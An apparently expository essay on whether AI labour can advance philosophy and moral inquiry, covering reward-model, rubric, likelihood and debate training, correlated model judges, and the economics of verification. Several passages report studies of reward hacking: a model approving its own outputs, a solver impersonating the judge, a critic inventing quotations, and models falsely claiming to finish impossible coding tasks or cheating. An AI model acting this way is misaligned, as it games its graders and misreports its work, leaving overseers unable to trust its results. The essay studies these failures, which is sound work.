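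Models seem to be getting better at judging arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tests them on rated philosophical arguments, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. For example, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1. This test also measures agreement with the ratings, which may be mistaken.

### Philosophers' own accounts

The most enthusiastic report comes from Will MacAskill, a moral philosopher at the research organisation Forethought. According to the summary of his February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill said ChatGPT Pro had given him an enormous boost in formal philosophy and let him work out mathematics beyond his training.

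He was working on what he calls the saturation view, a theory in population ethics, the part of ethics that compares populations of different sizes. If the value of a population is the sum of the value of its lives, then a large enough number of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller number with excellent lives. Most people find this hard to accept, and philosophers call it the repugnant conclusion. On the saturation view, variety is valuable in itself, so each additional life of the same kind adds less value than the last.

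An invented example shows how this could help. Suppose a barely good life is worth 1, and each further copy of it is worth half as much as the one before. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never reaches 2, so no number of copies could outweigh one excellent life worth 100. Real lives are never exact copies, so a full theory also needs a rule for how much value a life loses by resembling others.

ChatGPT therefore helped with the part of the theory that people can check. A mathematician could confirm that the formulas have the consequences MacAskill claims. The claim that variety is valuable in itself is a moral premise, and readers have to judge it by its implications, as they do with Singer's premise.

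Not all philosophers welcome this kind of help. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, posted on the blog Leiter Reports in August 2026, Daniel Kaufman criticizes colleagues who think the point of philosophy is to accumulate truths, no matter how they get them. He argues that philosophers have disagreed credibly about every significant subject for millennia and always will. In his view, philosophy is more like literature than science, so it matters whose voice and experience a work expresses. He also doubts that software can help anyone understand things it can't feel or care about. He adds that philosophers who work alone with a chatbot give up conversation with other people, which he considers essential to the subject.

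Some readers replied that philosophers have made moral progress, since hardly anyone now defends slavery. Another answered that philosophers may not deserve the credit, and that such a consensus can reverse. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero took a middle position and argued that even if philosophers never agree on a theory of the mind, they have learned which versions of each theory fail and why. Much of this work is trying one objection after another, which Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become extremely good at.

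Kaufman's argument is strongest when the value of the work lies in doing it. A student who has AI write an essay on Kant learns little about Kant, even if the essay is good. The argument is weaker against MacAskill's use of AI, because someone who wants to know whether a theory avoids the repugnant conclusion can use a correct derivation even if an AI produced it.

AI can also help philosophers keep track of what others have argued. For *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), the philosopher Max Noichl had GPT-4o read 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, pick out 6,059 positions, and record whether each paper argued for or against them. Noichl then mapped the papers, placing those on similar subjects close together but separating those that took opposite sides. The map showed distinct camps in several debates, including the one over utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

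Noichl doubted that models like those of 2024 would produce interesting philosophy on their own. When he had several debate each other, they repeated clichés. Models have improved a lot since then, though Bentham's Bulldog, as mentioned earlier, still estimates that they fall between most undergraduates and doctoral students.

### A forecast of faster progress

Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, predict that AI could affect philosophy as much as writing did. They wrote when GPT-4 was the leading language model. They expect tools that find and summarise papers, simulate a philosopher's views, translate arguments into formal logic, or trace the consequences of thousands of propositions at once.

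They argue that such tools would make philosophers much better at finding relevant literature, noticing errors and thinking of alternatives. Philosophers would then be more likely to hold more true views, or at least to get closer to them. Philosophy progresses when either happens, so AI would probably speed it up.

Given MacAskill's experience, it already looks plausible that the tools would make philosophers better at these tasks. It is more doubtful that better tools would lead to truer views, because a tool that finds the weak points in an argument also helps people with a false view to patch it. And because Clay and Ontiveros count intermediate steps as progress, their forecast could come true even if philosophers still disagreed about every large question.

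### Has AI settled a moral question?

None of these accounts, favourable or sceptical, describes AI settling a moral question or even narrowing disagreement about one. The studies of advice did not test for new results. Terwiesch says that GPT-4 had in effect "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", but even a perfect imitation of Appiah would give readers no moral knowledge beyond what they could already get from his column.

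MacAskill's theory comes closer, because it is new and AI helped develop it. But he credits ChatGPT with help on the mathematics. Forethought's page *William MacAskill* dates "The Saturation View" to 24 April 2026, and philosophers may take years to decide what they think of the view.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog expects future AI systems to somewhat surpass the best human philosophers, but doubts that this alone would bring agreement on the hardest questions. He gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't predict when. These odds are a personal judgement and aren't based on any test.

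AI's first widely accepted contribution to ethics may well be a proof that certain moral principles conflict, like Sen's result about the prude and his neighbour, because philosophers could accept such a proof whether a person or an AI found it.

### Who would referee AI-written philosophy?

Other philosophers can build on a result only if they hear about it and have reason to take it seriously, which in academic philosophy usually requires a journal article. In *Publishing Robots*, Rich Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should strongly consider a paper written entirely by AI if it is excellent. They imagine a philosopher who writes a superb paper in his sleep. Most people would want a journal to publish it, which seems to show that the paper itself matters, not how it was produced.

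Large numbers of AI-written papers could overwhelm editors, so Eva and colleagues propose a "Sponsorship Model". At least one human sponsor would have to read an AI-written paper, check its citations and vouch for its quality before submitting it to a journal. The journal would know that AI had written the paper and would put it through ordinary peer review. Eva and colleagues want people to stay involved partly because AI systems that reviewed each other's papers might drift away from the questions people care about.

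They also recommend a limit on numbers, and suggest several forms it could take:

- A journal reviews only a fixed number of AI papers a year.
- Each philosopher may sponsor only one a year.
- Every AI paper needs at least three sponsors.
- Anyone who sponsors a paper at a journal can't submit their own work there for a year.

The choice of rule makes a large difference. If 3,000 philosophers used their full allowance, a limit of one paper each would still permit 3,000 extra submissions a year. Also requiring three sponsors per paper would cut that to 1,000. The last rule would instead make sponsorship enough of a burden that people would save it for papers they really believed in.

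Sponsorship moves the first reading of an AI draft from referees, who have no say in what reaches them, to people who chose to generate or support the paper. Somebody still has to examine every draft, so the total amount of reading doesn't fall. The first readers may be too generous, especially if they expect some of the credit. Sponsorship also relies on honesty, because a philosopher who submits an AI-written paper under their own name avoids both the sponsor's check and the limit, and an editor may not be able to tell.

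## What can stand in for an automatic verifier?

A few thousand philosophers could sponsor a few thousand AI-written papers a year, but training a model by reinforcement learning can take hundreds of thousands of verdicts. Developers who want to train models on open-ended work therefore need verdicts that take less expert time. They have tried human ratings, written criteria that a language model applies, the probability the model assigns to a known good answer, and debates between models. A model can learn from all four, but it doesn't always learn to do better work.

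### Ratings by people

The oldest of these methods, mentioned earlier, uses a second model that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. This reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and its prediction depends on the difference between the two scores:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. The score then serves as the reward in training, so developers can use a limited number of human choices to grade as many answers as they need.

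A reward model learns what people approve of, which helps only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on ten scientific and technical topics that few non-specialists know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical life built from mirror images of natural molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, saw Claude Opus 4.5 argue for one of them, and chose again. Claude was equally likely to be assigned the true or the false statement.

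People chose correctly 51.3% of the time before hearing Claude and 48.8% afterwards. When true and false cases are equally common, 50% accuracy means that people accept both at the same rate. Their approval of Claude's case was therefore no evidence that it was correct, and a model trained on that approval would have learned only to persuade.

This was a harsh test, because developers don't normally instruct a model to defend falsehoods, and raters who compare two answers have more information than people who hear one side. But it shows what can happen when raters can't judge the subject themselves. Ratings of moral advice may have the same problem for a different reason. People rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct than a philosopher's, possibly because of its positive language. Training on such ratings would reinforce that language along with whatever was good about the advice.

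### Rubrics scored by a model judge

A rubric breaks the question "is this answer good?" into smaller ones. Someone, often a language model, writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades other models' answers, then decides which criteria an answer meets. In the simplest version,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

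Suppose a user wants a recipe that serves four, contains no nuts and takes under an hour, and the three criteria have equal weight. A recipe that meets two of them scores 2/3, whereas under pass-or-fail grading it would score 0.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, show why splitting the question can also make the reward more reliable. A judge that answers one yes-or-no question about the whole response makes one noisy decision. If it instead answers *K* smaller questions with independent errors, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4*K*). But incomplete answers now earn some reward, so a model may learn to give them instead of complete ones. In their experiments, rewards from a model judge raised a model's score by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can grade.

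They also tried letting a model grade itself. Its score on the same test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps, because the model could raise its reward by approving everything. To prevent this, they trained it on labelled examples of correct grading and penalised it for blanket approval.

A separate judge can fail too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) awarding credit. Every 25 steps, they used three leading models from different companies to check whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

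With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. That model had learned to produce answers that the weak judge overrated. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

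The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted remarks that were on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria in the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a statement about plasma volume in pregnancy. The trained model therefore wrote longer answers with more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues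 found that its answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

A rubric for moral reasoning would probably have the same weakness. MoReBench's criteria mostly list considerations that a good answer should raise, so a model trained on them could learn to raise as many as possible. The rubric also wouldn't reward one conclusion over another, since experts' answers on opposite sides of the same dilemma earned nearly equal scores.

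### The likelihood of a reference answer

If a good answer already exists, developers can use it without asking anyone to compare it with the model's. The model reads the prompt *p* and writes some reasoning *z*. The developers then insert the reference answer *a** after the reasoning and compute how probable the model finds it. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable earns a higher reward:

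reward = log *π*(*a** | *p*, *z*)

The logarithm matters for long answers. Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 90%. The probability of the whole answer is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 0.0000000007. If better reasoning raises each token to 91%, the whole answer's probability rises only to about 0.000000006, so a reward equal to the plain probability hardly changes. Its logarithm rises from −21.1 to −18.9, which is easily enough to learn from.

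*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets of tasks with long ones, including written proofs. On the short answers, the logarithmic reward matched or beat ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. On the long answers, the model learned nothing from the plain probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The logarithmic reward worked, but only as well as training the model to imitate the reference answers directly.

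The model's reasoning also got shorter. On problems with short answers, its length recovered later in training, but on problems with long answers, it stayed very short. When the researchers rewarded longer reasoning or limited how far the model could change, the model kept reasoning but performed worse. So it had mostly learned to write the expected answer straight away. The method did not help with proofs and essays the way RLVR helped with problems that have an answer key.

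Another problem is that the reward depends on wording. *RLPR* (2025) reports that multiplying the token probabilities makes the reward too sensitive to small variations such as synonyms, because a single unlikely word lowers the whole product. It averages the probabilities instead, so one unexpected word lowers the reward only slightly.

No formula helps when people dispute the reference answer. If a developer used Singer's essay as the reference for a question about charity, training would reward the model for reasoning that leads to Singer's conclusion. Training would run just as smoothly with a critic's essay as the reference, but the model would learn to reason towards the opposite conclusion.

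### Debate before a judge

Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the models being judged. One model proposes an answer, another looks for faults in it, and the judge decides after hearing both. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honest argument the winning strategy.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics at Google DeepMind. The same model played two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a problem, Bob criticised the solution, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results of the training.

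| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the answer key. This gain of two points is modest, but the critic had a more important effect later in training. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This would be very useful in a field without an answer key, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

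In early trials, Bob won nearly every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, which left him too little room to explain subtle errors properly. He kept quibbling over correct solutions even when told to confirm them, because his reward was higher if Alice lost. Against an even weaker judge, he invented quotations from her solution. Letting Alice reply made that judge's verdicts more reliable.

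Carro and colleagues tested debate on people, using the same unfamiliar topics. Participants who read two copies of Claude arguing for opposite statements improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers had balanced each group between people with true and false beliefs about the topics, so accuracy should have started near 50%. This group started lower than the group given only one side, so it had more room to improve. The gain is still encouraging because nobody told the readers which debater was right.

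Model judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. The inconsistency matters because only model judges are cheap enough for large-scale training.

Every question in these two experiments had a known answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones. In a moral debate, the losing side can also drop a premise and keep arguing, so the judge may reward whoever sounds more reasonable.

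### Errors that nobody catches

Researchers discovered all of these failures because they had a better check, such as an answer key or a stronger panel of judges. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and for which no better check exists. Companies may hand much of this research to AI systems and then rely on the results to decide whether the next system is safe.

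Their argument doesn't assume that any AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Some of the tasks have no clear criteria, and people make systematic errors when judging them. If reviewers can spot seven of ten common mistakes, training an AI on their verdicts may eliminate those seven. The same reviewers will then find nothing wrong with work that still contains the other three. Training improves the work, but it also makes a clean review much weaker evidence that the work is sound.

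Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. They can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

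People can also make mistakes when they combine results that are individually sound. Suppose a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each of ten studies would always clear a safe system but would clear a dangerous one only half the time. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the system, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would clear any system. If all ten clear the system, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 9%.

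In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. But an overconfident safety assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. Moral mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time, because a society can act on a false moral principle without any visible failure.

Direct evidence for the argument is limited, as one would expect if the errors go undetected. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time. But people caught those cases. The rubric experiment is closer to the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, because training steadily increased the share of credit that the weak judge awarded by mistake.

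### Can easier research improve the judging?

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, had already partly answered this worry. Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" if people have to judge it by thinking and arguing, because no experiment or formal proof is available when they need a verdict. Philosophy is a clear example. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual achievement in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't count here because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

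Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of judging conceptual research. But much alignment research is experimental, and he is more hopeful about handing that part to AI systems because people can check the results. These systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on methods for judging everything else. Such methods, including debate, are called scalable oversight because they are meant to help people judge work they couldn't judge well unaided.

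He suggests several experiments of this kind:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether an oversight method helps those people notice.
- Train a model on easy and medium problems that people can grade, then see how well it does on harder ones that they can still grade, as evidence about problems that they can't.

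Carlsmith also wants to examine how a model produces its answers. If researchers could tell from a model's internal workings that it was honestly trying to get an answer right, they would have some reason to trust work they couldn't check directly. He is unsure how well these methods will work. He doubts, for example, that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new work in string theory, even if they watched AI systems debate it.

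Bowkis and colleagues also recommend testing oversight methods on problems that experts can judge and non-experts can't. They worry more about the last step, from problems that someone can grade to problems that nobody can, because success there can't be measured directly. They add that splitting a hard question into smaller ones still leaves some that need judgement, and that existing methods don't recombine answers well when their errors are related.

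Carlsmith's approach seems promising for alignment research, where many of the hard questions will eventually have an answer because they are about how a system will behave. It would help less with ethics. Researchers could plant an invalid step in Singer's argument and count how many people find it, but they couldn't plant a wrong answer to the question of whether distance matters morally without first knowing the right one. The experiments could therefore make people better at judging moral reasoning without helping them choose better premises.

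### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog discusses plans for getting past this obstacle in philosophy. In one, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they agree with the philosophers' conclusions. Developers use the grades to train systems somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on.

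The plan assumes that graders at every level can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. This is plausible at the lowest level. Many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, did brilliant work, though few could have done it themselves. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this ability might stop at some level, but would be surprised if it stopped abruptly.

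It could also weaken gradually. Suppose each generation's grades correlate at 0.95 with those the previous generation would have given, and the differences are random. After ten generations, the correlation with the philosophers' own grades is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This decline would be good if the differences were improvements, since later graders are supposed to know better. But philosophers who disagreed with the tenth generation couldn't tell from the disagreement alone whether it had surpassed them or drifted from what they valued.

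Kenton and colleagues' experiment resembles a single rung of the ladder, with a weaker model grading another model that soon overtook it. The stronger model learned to fool its grader when there was no critic, but did much better with one, so a ladder would probably need something like debate at every level. The researchers could see the difference only because they had an answer key, which the philosophers would not have.

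Even a ladder that worked perfectly might not lead to one set of answers. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that the ideal Kantian philosopher is no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian. If so, grading for skill would produce superb defenders of both views. The blogger replies that people already seem to know some philosophical truths that logic alone can't establish, such as that the external world is real, so greater skill may reveal more of them. But nearly everyone starts out believing in the external world, while people start out disagreeing about how much they owe to strangers.

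### Trusting whatever works on checkable questions

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan is one by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several extremely capable AI systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would test all the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting to see which constitution did best, then ask the system with that constitution about philosophy.

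This works only if methods that are good on checkable questions are also good on the others. There is some reason to think they are. Carlsmith suggests that a lot of philosophy may be ordinary clear reasoning and habits that have worked in fields with more objective answers, such as preferring simple theories. A system that ignored evidence or contradicted itself would do badly at forecasting, and it would be untrustworthy on ethics too. The tests might also remove biases such as treating a disaster that kills a million people as hardly worse than one that kills a thousand.

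But the tests can't distinguish between constitutions that differ only in their moral starting points. Ruth and Omar, the two readers who disagreed about Singer's argument, might be equally good at mathematics and forecasting. A system that reasoned like Ruth would then score the same as one that reasoned like Omar, and choosing between them would require a moral judgement. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning well may not be enough without the right intuitions.

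A preference for simplicity could also work well in physics but badly in ethics. Simple physical laws have made very accurate predictions, but that doesn't show the correct moral theory is simple. If what people value is complicated, a constitution that won because it favoured simple theories would lead its system to ignore some of those values.

Developers could test part of the plan in advance by choosing a constitution based only on its results in mathematics and physics, then checking whether it also did best at forecasting. If it didn't, there would be little reason to trust it on ethics. Success would strengthen the case for the plan, though ethics, unlike those three fields, has no answers to compare with.

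### Why agreement between models may mean little

Developers could also train many models separately and trust the answers the models agree on. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the models should converge on the truth if they are tracking it. Developers could also compare methods, since an answer reached by both the ladder and Shulman's plan would deserve more trust than an answer from either alone.

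The argument assumes that the models wouldn't agree if they were wrong. That is reasonable if their errors are independent, but models trained on similar text in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes. The cost of this is easy to calculate. Suppose *n* judges each make errors with variance *σ*², and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

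With *m* independent judges it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Judges | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.3 | Worth at *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A panel can never be worth more than 1/*r* independent judges, however many members it has. In the earlier example of 101 independent people who were each right 60% of the time, the majority was right about 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, even 1,000 people with the same accuracy are worth only about three independent ones, and the majority vote of three is right about 65% of the time.

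Correlations this large are realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten model judges on 1,133 pairs of answers, which made the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. Varying the model family, prompt or training run did not eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges, a correlation of roughly 0.44. That panel was not meaningfully better than its best member.

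Researchers can't do the same calculation for moral questions, because without an answer key they can measure how often models agree but not how often they make the same mistake. If 1,000 models all answer that distance makes no moral difference, the answer may be true, or the models may have been trained on the same philosophers' work and on ratings from people with similar opinions.

Letting the models discuss the question first can make matters worse. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of the same model, each of which read a debate and gave its own answer before the discussion. During the discussion, copies in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as copies in the majority. A lone copy with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone copy with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Discussion helped panels of seven that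 mixed models from different companies, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no clear difference.

Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if their training had pushed them toward different conclusions. Developers could train some models on texts from societies with very different moral traditions, collect their answers before letting them communicate, and look for shared conclusions that were rare in all of the texts. The models might still share an error that people everywhere make. Disagreement would be easier to interpret. If two equally capable models accepted the same facts and still gave opposite answers about distance, at least one would be wrong, assuming the question has a single right answer.

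## Would more AI labour settle moral questions or only multiply arguments?

AI systems can write moral arguments far faster than people can read them. For an argument to help settle a question, someone has to examine it and other people have to decide whether to accept it. A moral question is settled when competent people who have examined the arguments accept an answer and build on it, as mathematicians do with a theorem.

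### A model of inquiry

Suppose philosophers write 200 arguments a year about some moral question and have time to examine 100 of them carefully. If AI raises the output to 20,000 and the same people do all the reading, the share they examine falls from half to 0.5%.

Suppose also that one argument in ten is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Readers who choose at random will read about 10 sound arguments a year, both before and after the increase. But the number of sound arguments that nobody reads will rise from about 10 to about 1,990.

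Let *A* be the number of arguments written in a year, *C* the number that people or machines can examine, and *q* the share that are sound. If examiners accept a share *s* of the sound arguments and a share *f* of the unsound ones, then each year they accept

min(*A*, *C*) × *q* × *s* sound arguments
min(*A*, *C*) × (1 − *q*) × *f* unsound arguments

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

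If AI can examine arguments reliably, *C* grows with *A*. Multiplying both by 100 gives 10,000 examined arguments a year, and with *s* at 80%, the number of sound arguments accepted rises from 8 to 800. Many would repeat each other, so the number of settled answers would probably rise by less, but it would keep rising. Formal mathematics works roughly like this, because Lean can check large numbers of proofs.

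If people trust only arguments that humans have examined, *C* stays at 100 and human attention limits how many questions get settled. Writing 20,000 arguments instead of 200 then settles more questions only if it gives people a better selection to read.

If examination can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones, *s* equals *f*. Examiners who accept half of everything would accept 1,000 sound arguments and 9,000 unsound ones from the pile of 20,000. One accepted argument in ten would be sound, the same as in the whole pile. Adding writers or examiners doesn't change that proportion.

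AI could help human readers by choosing what they read, even if nobody trusts it to make the final decision. Suppose one argument in ten is sound, people have time to read 100, and an AI screener passes 80% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones. From 200 arguments, it passes 16 sound and 36 unsound ones. People who read all 52, and then 48 of the rejects, find about 17 sound arguments. From 20,000 arguments, the screener passes 5,200, of which 31% are sound, so people who read 100 of those find about 31.

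That is three times what they would find by reading at random. But the screener passes 100 arguments once the total reaches about 385, and writing more adds nothing unless the screener becomes more accurate. Screening therefore makes better use of human attention but doesn't remove the limit.

### Which limit applies to which question?

The logic, facts and moral premises of a single argument, such as Singer's about charity, can face different limits.

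| Question | What examining it takes | Likely effect of more AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Can two moral principles both hold without exceptions? | A formal proof, and a person to confirm that it states the principles fairly | More settled answers |
| Does one charity save more lives per pound than another? | Evidence from the field | Faster analysis, but some data take years to collect |
| Does an objection defeat a theory, or only a crude version of it? | Readers who know the theory well | Little, until people trust AI readers |
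| May people give extra weight to their own interests? | No accepted test | More arguments on both sides |

The last row is open to dispute. If moral realists are right, and careful reflection leads people towards the truth even slightly more often than away from it, then *s* is larger than *f* for that question too, and more examination would eventually help. But without an answer key, nobody can measure *s* and *f* to check whether this is the case.

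A question can also move up the table when part of philosophy becomes a separate field. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* gives the example of economics, which has roots in moral philosophy. Economists can now measure how a tax affects poor households, but those measurements don't settle how much inequality is fair. AI labour might similarly make part of a moral question testable without resolving the rest.

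### The economics of checking

Companies face the same bottleneck when AI produces more reports or code than their staff can review. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a whole economy this way. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They give each task two costs:

cost to automate = *i* / *K*
cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *i* measures how hard the task is to automate, and *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI. The expert who checks the work earns a wage *w* and has built up experience *S*. The delay *t* is how long it takes to find out the truth about the result, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a start-up investment.

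In the model, a company can safely use AI work only if automating the task costs less than human labour and verifying the result costs less than a budget *B*. Suppose an expert costs £100 an hour, the expert's experience *S* is 1 and the budget is £400. The company can then afford to check any result with a delay of up to four hours. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate but doesn't change the four-hour limit. Doubling the expert's experience would raise the limit to eight hours if the wage stayed the same.

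Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification capacity "strictly" caps the value people get from AI. Their production equations are less strict than that. The amount of verified AI work is the verifiable share of tasks multiplied by the total amount of AI labour, so it keeps growing even if the share stays the same. The equations then combine it with human oversight:

effective labour = (human oversight)^(1−*α*) × (measurable work)^*α*

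With *α* at ½, a hundredfold increase in measurable work raises effective labour tenfold even if human oversight doesn't grow, and effective labour has no ceiling. It would have one if measurable work and oversight were harder to substitute for each other than in this model, as Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. The model also subtracts an amount for unchecked AI work, which can use up resources without giving people what they wanted.

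The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The model assumes that human time is limited, and its simplified version takes the wage and the checking budget as given. Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI systems make correlated errors when they check each other, so using AI as the checker creates false confidence. They count any check that a machine can perform, such as running a test on a program, as ordinary production. Human oversight then includes only the checks that machines can't yet do, so it is scarce partly by definition.

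The model also predicts that experts will become scarcer. People gain experience by doing routine work or practising, and lose it at a rate *d*, so in the long run

*S* = (routine work + practice) / *d*

If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody replaces that work with other practice, *S* eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. "The ladder is breaking," Catalini says in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. Philosophy could have the same problem, because students learn to judge arguments partly by writing their own. If they leave the writing to AI, the next generation may be unable to examine 100 arguments a year, or may examine them less well.

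For some tasks, the outcome takes so long to appear that no budget would be enough to verify the work, which Catalini and colleagues call a "structural blind spot". Disputed moral premises resemble these tasks, except that they have no eventual outcome to check. An investor might wait 20 years to learn whether an investment made money, but more time and money would not help anyone find out whether distance matters morally.

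### Will philosophy fall behind technology?

If machines can check technical work but only people can examine philosophy, AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who doubts that anyone understands how philosophy works, has worried about this for years. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many hard philosophical questions. He lists several ways people might get them, such as teaching AI systems to reason philosophically as we do, or halting new technology and spending thousands of years thinking. He finds it hard to see any of them working without something going wrong.

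Dai describes some possible consequences in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. People might use future technology to make their current values permanent, perhaps to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. AI systems might also manipulate them with bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. A commenter asked why this would be worse than AI proposing economic policies that only look good. Dai answered that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy.

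The title refers to a fault in the image generators of the time, which made attractive landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers. Dai thought this was not a very hard problem in the long run, because anyone can spot a bad hand and developers can always photograph more good ones. He later reported that generated hands had become much better. In philosophy, by contrast, readers can't easily tell how good an argument is, and producing more first-rate work to train on is slow.

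One commenter suggested that the landscapes might have been as wrong as the hands, but that people don't notice errors in landscapes. Dai replied that a human artist who could paint such landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right. He is probably correct about the pictures, but the commenter's suggestion is worrying for philosophy. An AI system's moral arguments could look better than its pictures of hands only because readers are worse at noticing errors in moral arguments.

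Technology already advances faster than philosophy, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the gap would grow any faster with AI than without it. He suspected that the gap might even shrink, because people are only just capable of philosophy, which could leave AI more room to improve on them there. But he described these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong. Dai replied that companies would put more money into technical ability because customers want it. He also thought the obvious ways of training AI to do philosophy were risky, since there are no experiments to correct it when it goes wrong.

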